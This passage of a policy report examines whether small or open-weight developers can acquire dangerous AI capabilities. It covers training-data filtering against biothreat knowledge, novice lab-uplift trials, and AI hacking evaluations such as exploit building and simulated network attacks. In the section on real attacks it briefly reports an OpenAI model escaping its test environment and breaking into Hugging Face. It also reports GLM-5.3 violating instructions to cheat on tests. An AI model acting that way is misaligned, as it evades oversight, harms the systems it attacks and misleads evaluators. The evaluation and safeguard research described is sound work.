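Rathi and Radford measured the slowdown by matching losses. They trained a series of unfiltered models and plotted their loss on medical articles against training compute. They then took a filtered model, found its loss on the same articles, and read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. The slowdown is

S = C_f / C_b

where C_f is the compute used to train the filtered model and C_b is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss.

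At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a 1.8-billion-parameter model takes about 3.9 × 10^20 FLOP to train. Dividing by 7,000 gives 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP, enough to train a model of about 22 million parameters on unfiltered data. That is about an eighth of the compute used for the smallest model in the series, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extrapolating the unfiltered curve below the range of models that Rathi and Radford trained. The 30-fold figure for document filtering is more reliable because it falls well within that range.

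The experiment compared models trained on almost no medical text with unfiltered models, which had the normal amount for an educational web corpus. Anyone who trains on such a corpus already has that benefit. This is the main reason the result doesn't show that a developer who adds specialist text would get a 7,000-fold saving. Doubling the normal amount could make far less difference, since the extra pages will often repeat what is already in the corpus.

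The ratio also grows with scale in a way that a saving wouldn't. Suppose the unfiltered models' loss on medical text falls as C^(−a) and the filtered models' loss falls as C^(−b), with b smaller than a because the filtered models learn medicine more slowly. Setting the losses equal gives

S ∝ C_f^(1 − b/a)

If filtering worked perfectly, b would be zero and the filtered models would never improve at medicine. The slowdown, S, would then rise in proportion to compute, reaching about 18 million at the small developer's limit of 10^24 FLOP, even though the filtered model would be no worse at medicine than the one with a slowdown of 7,000. Although a huge slowdown shows that compute is a poor substitute for the missing text, it doesn't follow that the text could replace a huge amount of compute, because an unfiltered model still needs compute to learn from the text.

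Loss also exaggerates the damage somewhat. A model that has never had to predict medical words will do very badly at predicting them, whatever else it understands. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, so they also used exams and open questions. These tests confirmed that the models had lost most of their medical ability but don't give a compute multiplier.

The result does support the narrower but important claim that a much smaller model trained on text about a subject could know more about it than a frontier model whose developer filtered that subject out. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP could then be a better source on the subject than one trained with 10^26, so ranking the two by compute would put them in the wrong order. It is uncertain how far this holds for very large models. Rathi and Radford warn that a big enough model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip past the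 filter, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool.

### Models trained without biothreat text

The closest experiment to the real concern comes from O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. By the formula 6ND, one such run takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, around 2% of a small developer's limit. (Their own estimate is 3.1 × 10^22, because they saved memory by repeating some calculations.)

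The filter started with a list of about 6,000 technical terms. It kept every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was over 90% of documents. The "strong" version removed all the rest. In the "weak" version, a classifier checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training, which used the best and most specialised text, and put harmless ones back. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the compute for training.

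The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but isn't dangerous in itself. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

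| Model | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering the training data reduced the models' scores to chance on the harder version of the test and barely affected their performance elsewhere. Their multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance, perhaps because the models had learned general strategies for answering such questions.

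O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, barely better than always picking the longest answer. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can stop a weak model from acquiring a small amount of knowledge. A frontier model could work out some of the missing facts from the other biology it had learned, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale.

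The team then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers to teach them what they had missed. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of this kind of training, whereas filtering was still effective after 10,000.

The cost of compute contributes almost nothing to this resistance. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a two-thousandth of the original run. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to do this much training could easily do more, and they expect the real obstacle to be a shortage of good text. The papers and test questions behind WMDP cost over $200,000 to put together, even though they cover only a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Collecting truly dangerous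 material would take more expertise.

Filtering gave much less protection when the researchers supplied the information. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model with it. They could still use facts they were given, and a model connected to a search engine can look up whatever has been published. Combining filtering with other safeguards helped, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

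Both experiments suggest that a small developer's model learns about as much dangerous biology as its training text contains. The public web corpora that small developers download usually still contain this material, so models trained on them will learn some of it. Teaching them more requires scarce text that experts must select. Because adapting a released model is the cheapest option for a small developer, filtering does the most good when the makers of open-weight models do it before release, as Moonshot did in 2026 with material on cyberattacks.

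### Why facts are easier to remove than habits

In a 2026 post, Rosser and Lee found that filtering often had very little effect on what a model learned. This seems to contradict the findings above, but they were trying to remove habits of conversation and filtered data from a different stage of training.

Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a pretrained 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples of reasoning and conversation. The model picked up several habits, such as bolding phrases, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users their feelings were valid. For each habit, they scored every example by how much it seemed to contribute, removed the top-scoring 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

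Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid". Removing fifty times that many examples didn't stop the model from using such phrases, and removing all bold formatting from the examples didn't stop it from using bold. Most of the habits even appeared in a model trained only on programming problems.

Faulty methods for choosing the examples don't seem to explain this. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave badly misaligned answers 19% of the time. Their best method found 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it flagged brought the rate to zero.

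They think the model had already learned the habits during pretraining, as parts of a general picture of how an AI assistant behaves. Almost any fine-tuning on an assistant's answers brings out the whole picture, so no particular examples are responsible. Refusing harmful requests was the exception. The model refused less often when they removed the relevant examples and more often again when they restored them, which suggests that it learned to refuse from the fine-tuning itself.

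A model can't infer an obscure fact about biology from the general style of its training text, and only a few documents contain that fact. If those documents are missing, the model has nowhere else to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish this kind of knowledge from "propensities", such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with a harmful request. Filtering toxic text has given much less reliable results than filtering science, and some models trained on toxic text were better at resisting attempts to make them produce it.

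Helping with a biological weapon would take both specific facts and general abilities, such as planning an experiment or working out why one failed. Filtering can remove the facts, but removing all the text behind the general abilities would also remove much of what makes the model useful. Filtering works best on abilities that depend heavily on rare facts. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, is weakest on those same abilities, so a small developer can't easily use it to get around a filter.

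### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Biological sequence models matter here too, alongside language models. They train on strings of letters that stand for the units of DNA or proteins. Like language models, they learn to predict missing or upcoming letters, and in doing so they learn which sequences are likely to work in a living cell. Researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design new proteins.

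Even the largest sequence models take little compute to train by the standards of language models. Evo 2, a DNA model released by the Arc Institute and its partners in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion parameters.

| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP frontier run |
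| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESM3 | Protein | About 1.1 × 10^24 | 1/450 |
| Evo 2 | DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 1/220 |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | Language | About 1.1 × 10^24 | 1/450 |

A small developer could almost train ESM3 today, and most biological sequence models are much smaller. The compute for this kind of model is already affordable, so small developers don't need better data to bring it within reach. A US executive order, since revoked, set a separate compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

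What a biological sequence model can do depends mostly on which sequences and measurements it was trained on. A language model trained on general text still learns a fair amount of biology from textbooks, news stories and encyclopaedias. A sequence model can't fill gaps in its data this way, and what it learns from one group of organisms carries over only partly to distant ones. Sequences alone also give limited information about what a protein does, and measuring that takes slow, expensive laboratory work.

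More compute and broader data don't always make up for a lack of targeted data, so a small team with the right dataset can do better at modelling DNA than a larger team with more chips. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, a review by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a benchmarking study of DNA models. General-purpose models did worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity and at finding the mutations that change it, though fine-tuning might close the gap.

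Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data because their sequences were among the riskiest. They reported that the model predicted such sequences poorly and did little better than chance when judging mutations in proteins from human viruses. It still performed well on the organisms in its training data. The loss on viral sequences was much larger than the drop from 43% to 34% that O'Brien and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, as expected if Evo 2 had no other way to learn the material.

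### Restricting access to the riskiest data

A developer that leaves dangerous data out of training limits only its own model. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control access to the data itself, using levels similar to the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Almost all biological data would stay open. For a small amount of the most sensitive new data, such as measurements of what makes a pathogen more dangerous, researchers would have to prove who they are and work inside a secure computing system.

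Restricting data would work best before the data is published. Restricting a dataset that thousands of people have already downloaded achieves little, and much of the knowledge in the scientific literature is already that widely available. Restrictions would also slow down work on vaccines and treatments, which uses the same data. That slowdown seems acceptable if the restricted class stays small, but officials would have to decide which data to restrict before anyone knows what a future model could learn from it.

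EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the filtering experiments, suggests that a company could keep sensitive facts out of a model and give verified scientists access to them in a separate database. This takes advantage of a weakness of filtering, since a filtered model can still use facts that someone supplies. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users. Both arrangements depend on the company keeping control of the model or the database, so they offer little protection once an unfiltered model's weights are public.

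Some developers of biological tools publish their results but withhold the code, the parameters or part of the method. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, may weaken this safeguard. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), introduces a test of whether leading agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If agents become good at this, withholding code will protect very little. Data would be harder to recreate, because an agent can't recover thousands of unpublished measurements from a paper that only summarises them.

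Agents also change who can use tools that are already public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can run parts of a design process by themselves, whereas earlier models could only explain the steps. Someone who couldn't have operated a specialised model may now be able to ask an agent to do it, and an expert can test far more designs than before. Because the ability comes from combining a general agent with a specialised model, the compute used to train either one is a poor predictor of what they can do together.

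### Do knowledge scores predict help in a laboratory?

By early 2025, language models were outscoring specialists on written tests of biology. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. If written scores were a good guide to how much a model helps in practice, a novice with such a model should have been able to do work that normally takes years of training.

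Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that were safe stand-ins for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

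Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (5.2% against 6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio of the completion rate with models to the rate without runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

Growing cells was the easiest of the core tasks, and 68.8% of the group with models succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the group without. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it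 deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it suggests a modest benefit.

Hong and colleagues see a gap between test scores and practical use. One possible reason is that the work requires tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only by doing it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, ahead of any single model, which fits that explanation. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, novices will benefit only slowly from better models, however those models were trained.

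A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the failure to the models. It looked at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials before doing any work by hand. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people who got that far with a model's help as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

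Among people with a workable choice of materials, 21% completed the task on the original count and 41% on the new one. Of the 48 who failed, 31 had a plan that couldn't have succeeded however skilled they were. Some of those 31 would probably have failed even with a workable plan, and the people who chose correctly may already have been more capable, so 41% is best read as an upper estimate. Even so, a good part of what looked like clumsiness was bad planning, which better advice could fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

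Other evidence suggests that models help most with the parts of biology that people do at a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks. That is well above the upper end of the range from the laboratory trial. The two studies used different tasks and measures of success, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the direction of the difference is consistent with what Rodriguez and colleagues found in the transcripts.

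Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience in the laboratory was never a strong defence. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory work among the SecureBio scientists involved, they believe the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The trial partly supports this view, since over half the participants without a model managed to grow cells. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to practise, which counts against it.

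The newest trial is too small to answer this question. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 novices wrote plans for a dangerous project with help from either Beam, the company's new model, or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. But the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, one extreme result affected the averages, and the trial covered only planning for a single pathogen. Comparing two models also can't show how much better either is than a search engine. The comparison was useful for the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available.

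The models that gave novices modest help in these 2025 trials were frontier models at the time. Open-weight models have usually trailed the frontier by less than a year, so a small developer can probably now download a model of similar general ability and get that level of help without training one from scratch.

The trials also suggest that a specialist model trained from scratch would struggle to analyse a particular problem correctly and to interpret vague questions from people who don't know what to ask. The 2025 models were weak at both, despite excellent scores on written biology tests. More biology text seems unlikely to fix either weakness. Broad training and practice on long tasks are more likely to help, but they are harder for a small developer to afford than a collection of papers.

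Forecasters expect the risk of an outbreak to rise by a smaller factor than novices' success in the laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they would expect double the chance of a human-caused outbreak if a future version of the Active Site trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. A fivefold effect would be well above anything the 2025 trial found, but that trial tested models that are now more than a year old.

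## What can small and open models already do in hacking, fraud and persuasion?

Small models can already write persuasive messages, imitate voices and spot some software flaws when someone shows them the right piece of code. They are much worse at searching a whole program for flaws. In published tests, only far larger models have built working attacks or broken into a simulated company network. Some of those large models are open-weight, and in mid-2026 the best of them were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. A hacker therefore gains much more by downloading a large model than by training a small one. For fraud and persuasion, models within a small developer's limit of 10^24 FLOP seem good enough for much of the work.

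Hacking also differs from dangerous biology in that all the work happens on computers, so a model can carry out each step itself and get immediate feedback on whether it worked. This makes hacking, like programming, well suited to reinforcement learning.

### The stages of an attack on software

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its authors never intended, such as reading private files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker who starts with nothing but the target's software has several different jobs to do:

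- Search the code, which may run to hundreds of thousands of files, for parts worth examining.
- Spot a flaw in one of those parts.
- Check that the flaw is real and serious.
- Build an exploit that works despite the target's protections.
- Run a longer operation, moving from the first machine to others until the attacker reaches the data or controls they want.

Attackers can skip some of these. Someone with a stolen password, or an exploit that is already public, can start with the break-in.

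In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and had built exploits for some of them. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could secure important systems before similar models became widely available. If small models could already do the same work, this restriction would give defenders very little extra time.

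### Spotting a flaw in code that someone has picked out

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that much cybersecurity work doesn't need a model like Mythos. He founded AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing security flaws. He took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, extracted the relevant code, and gave it to eight cheap or open models with some context about what the code did.

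All eight models flagged a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens to run. Training a model with that many active parameters would take 46 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small developer could probably afford the pretraining. The developer would still need to match OpenAI's data and post-training.

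The models differed sharply on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. GPT-OSS-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, worked out the whole problem, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 worked out most of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which uses six times as many parameters per token as GPT-OSS-120b, rated the code as robust. The number of parameters a model uses doesn't by itself determine how well it does on this task. Differences in training data or post-training may explain the ranking, but the test didn't separate their effects.

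A reader then noticed that the smallest model also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort reran six of the models three times on each version.

| Model | Runs that flagged the flawed code | Runs that correctly cleared the repaired code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
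| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Two-thirds of the runs on repaired code raised a false alarm. This makes the original eight out of eight much less impressive, because a model that calls everything vulnerable would get the same score. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them seriously flawed. A model that flags all five, plus two-thirds of the sound ones, produces almost 6,700 reports, of which more than 99.9% are false. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because the repaired function closely resembles the flawed one. Even a 5% rate would produce about 500 false reports to check.

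Larger models make this mistake too. In another test, Fort gave more than 25 models a short program that appears vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 got it right, while most of Anthropic's models and every version of GPT-4.1 got it wrong. The program comes from a well-known set of exercises, so it was probably in some models' training data.

Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. A cheap model can read all the code, and other tools and people can filter out its mistakes. Reading a codebase of 100 million tokens once would cost only $11 at GPT-OSS-20b's price. This conclusion suits AISLE, which sells such a system, but the company has results to support it. It reports more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, and says it found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it.

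That record doesn't show that small models are enough, because AISLE has used many models, including Anthropic's. In a later reply to critics, Fort credits cheaper models fine-tuned for the task, combined with good software around them. Specialist data may therefore help a small model at this stage, though he doesn't compare results with and without the fine-tuning. Security experts also designed the system and decided what it should look for, so an attacker without those skills couldn't get the same results just by downloading a small model.

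### Searching without being told where to look

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test closer to Anthropic's original search. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, used the same FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws but gave the models the whole file containing each flaw. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two models it counts as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw.

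None of the 80 attempts produced a fully correct answer. Only three, two from GPT-5.4 and one from Qwen, put the right function first and explained part of what was wrong with it.

The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the function containing the flaw. On the FreeBSD flaw, Opus and GPT-5.4 explained part of the problem in all eight attempts, and Qwen did so in six. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus and Qwen each gave one complete answer, while Gemini missed the flaw every time. Semgrep argues that AISLE's prompts gave models even more help by describing how the vulnerabilities worked, and that recognising a known flaw is far easier than discovering one.

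The objection is a good one, but Semgrep's results also support part of Fort's argument. Frontier models also failed on whole files, so using a bigger model didn't fix the problem, but almost all the models did better when given the right function. Semgrep found that ordinary rule-based scanning tools could pick out promising code for the models, and that this gave better results than asking about whole files. Semgrep has an interest in this finding, since it advertises a product that combines such tools with models and claims the product finds up to eight times as many true positives as models alone.

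Neither company compared its results with Mythos under the same conditions. According to Fort's summary, Anthropic's setup let Mythos rank files, form ideas about possible flaws, test them by running the program and check the results. Semgrep used a plain prompt. We therefore can't tell how much of Mythos's success came from a better model and how much from being able to test its ideas.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* adds some evidence that the setup matters. Vidoc used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 with a fixed procedure for reviewing code in chunks, and concluded that public models already have the abilities Anthropic describes. But both models were frontier models a few months earlier, so the result doesn't show what a small model could find.

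### Building a working exploit

AISLE asked its models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw but didn't ask them to build and test an exploit. Several gave sensible outlines, but none came up with the method Mythos had used to get round a practical obstacle. Fort accepts that Mythos stands apart in this kind of inventive engineering. Semgrep's *Mythos* also describes exploit building as the model's biggest advance.

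Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the company released the model's weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model receives a flaw and earns credit for each milestone toward full control of the target.

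Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76%, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. The gap was wider at the last milestone, full control, which the US models reached in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 didn't reach in any.

Kimi K3 couldn't finish the hardest tasks, even though it has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing it at four bits per parameter takes 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about eighteen H100 chips, and a small developer couldn't come close to training a model like this. A high parameter count is evidently not enough for exploit building, and the models that could do it came from the companies with the most compute.

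### Running a long operation

The British institute also tests whether models can carry out attacks that take many steps. In a simulated company network called The Last Ones, a model must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten.

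One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can try again or try other targets. If the success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, twenty tries give an 88% chance of at least one success. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access.

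The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one. Nobody is defending it, no alarms go off when the model acts conspicuously, and its designers made sure that a route through it exists. A model that relies on many clumsy attempts would do worse against a company that notices the first one.

It isn't clear what holds the open models back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes GLM-5.2 as keeping pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalling. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. A developer might fix the first problem by training on specialist examples, but the second probably needs a lot of practice on long tasks, which requires more compute.

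### How far behind are open models at hacking?

AISI measured the lag in July 2026 by comparing open-weight models with closed models that had performed about equally well. It used the simulated network and 70 narrower tasks, such as finding flaws in websites or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of these suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

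On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind, so AISI gives an overall lag of four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models, so it probably understated their abilities slightly.

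Open models were also much cheaper to use. The table compares the prices of each open model with those of the closed model that did equally well on the narrow tasks. Costs per task include only tasks that both models solved every time.

| Models compared | 100-million-token attack run | Average narrow task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 / Opus 4.6 | $46 / $85 | $6.12 / $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro / Opus 4.5 | $1.19 / $85 | $0.28 / $12.50 |

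V4-Pro's price of $1.19 per attempt is somewhat misleading, because the model didn't get as far through the network as even a weaker closed model from seven months earlier. For narrow tasks it can do reliably, though, an attacker could make more than forty attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.5. These are the developers' list prices, and someone running the models on their own chips would pay a different amount.

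An open model can trail by only a few months and still score far lower. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. As a result, Kimi K3, released in July, scored far below models about three months older. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, open models would have matched the April models between August and November, but AISI warned that its measurements couldn't be used to predict whether they would.

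Later results suggest that the lag has stayed roughly the same. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model came only slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a limited group, in a November test by the evaluation company Vals. The tests differ too much to show whether the lag is shrinking.

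Some scores may also overstate what a model can do. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks but, in separate tests, violated its instructions to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that looks up an answer gets the same score as one that works it out, unless the testers check how it reached the answer.

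### Does the ability come from security data?

Moonshot AI has published a rare comparison of the same model with and without security training data. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. During development, the company noticed that the model was steadily improving at building exploits. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in the mid-training data (the more specialised text that developers use between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

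Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to release, but kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and must take control of the target within three attempts. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

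| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with security data (unreleased) | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security data and by 47.7 points, about 83% as much, when Moonshot removed that data.

This calculation slightly understates the importance of the security data, because scores have less room to rise as they approach 100%. Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. We can allow for this limit by using odds, the number of successes for each failure. The odds were 0.5 for Kimi K3, 4.3 for the released K3.1 Pro and 9.5 for the unreleased version. General training multiplied the odds by about 8.5, and the security data multiplied them by another 2.2. Measured in doublings of the odds, the security data accounts for around 27% of the improvement.

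By either measure, most of the gain came from general skill at programming and long tasks. A vulnerability is a kind of bug, and an exploit is a program, so a model that learns to debug large projects learns much of what an attacker needs. Learning to debug doesn't teach a model obscure biological facts, which is why filtering worked so much better on them.

But the experiment probably understates how much security text contributes overall. According to Maier, Moonshot filtered the mid-training and reinforcement learning data. Kimi K3 had already gone through pretraining, and any large collection of web pages and code includes bug reports, security advisories and discussions of past attacks. To measure the full effect of this material, a developer would have to remove it before pretraining and train the model again from scratch.

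Moonshot also used its own test, which must be easier than ExploitBench, because Kimi K3 took control in a third of Moonshot's tasks but in none of the 41 on ExploitBench. The released model's 81% therefore doesn't mean it had overtaken the US models that took control in 20 of those 41.

The Decoder offered a different explanation for Kimi K3's weak results in July. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's outputs, as US officials allege, those outputs would have contained plenty of ordinary programming but very few exploits, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. That might leave K3 good at programming but bad at hacking. But if a lack of exploit examples had been the main problem, more training without security data shouldn't have raised the score from 33% to 81% in K3.1 Pro. More practice on long programming tasks seems a better explanation, although Moonshot hasn't said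 exactly what the additional training contained.

For a small developer, a collection of security text looks useful as an addition to a strong programming model, but not as a replacement for one. Distillation can transfer a good deal of programming skill with little compute, so a small model could become a capable assistant for narrow hacking tasks. The large gain in Moonshot's experiment came from extensive reinforcement learning on a model with trillions of parameters. No published result shows the same training working on a model that a small developer could afford to pretrain.

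Removing the data also gives the public limited protection, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune K3.1 Pro on security material, which is far easier to find than dangerous biological data. Moonshot wanted only to avoid extending what the best available models could do. It says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

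Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists several real operations in which AI did much of the work. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, found previously unknown vulnerabilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-August, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

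These cases show that an AI system can complete a real attack, but they are poor evidence about small models. The Hugging Face attack came from a frontier company's models. The first campaign was discovered because a frontier company could see how people were using its service. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how people use it on private chips, so public cases will tend to overrepresent closed models.

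Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber operations for the US government, argues that testing models on their own understates the danger. It would assess the whole system, including the software that runs the model, the tools it can use and how much it may do without human approval. That matches the AISLE and Semgrep results, where narrowing the search often mattered more than the choice of model. A weaker model could therefore become more useful to attackers without any new training if someone wrote better software around it. Defenders can use the same approach. Hugging Face relied partly on open-weight models to fight off the July attack, according to The Decoder.

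### Fraud and disinformation on ordinary hardware

A model needs much less capability to write a fraudulent email or a fake social media post than to write an exploit. Puri simulated fraud and fake social media campaigns, each based on a real case, to estimate how much computing power criminals would need to run them using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

| Campaign | Real case | What the models had to produce |
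| --- | --- | --- |
| Business email fraud | Theft of over $46 million from Ubiquiti, 2015 | About ten emails to each of 1,000 employees |
| Disinformation | A network of 13,000 automated accounts posting about Brexit | About 65,000 short posts |
| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images, 2019 | About 100,000 images |
| Voice fraud | Telephone scams, 2023 | Spoken replies within a second or two |

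He measured how much computation each piece of text, image or audio took on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip several generations old. He then varied the size of the models and campaigns thousands of ways, and widened the resulting range tenfold in each direction in case he had overcounted or undercounted the computation. A V100 or a high-end Apple desktop could handle most of the range for each campaign. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the upper estimates.

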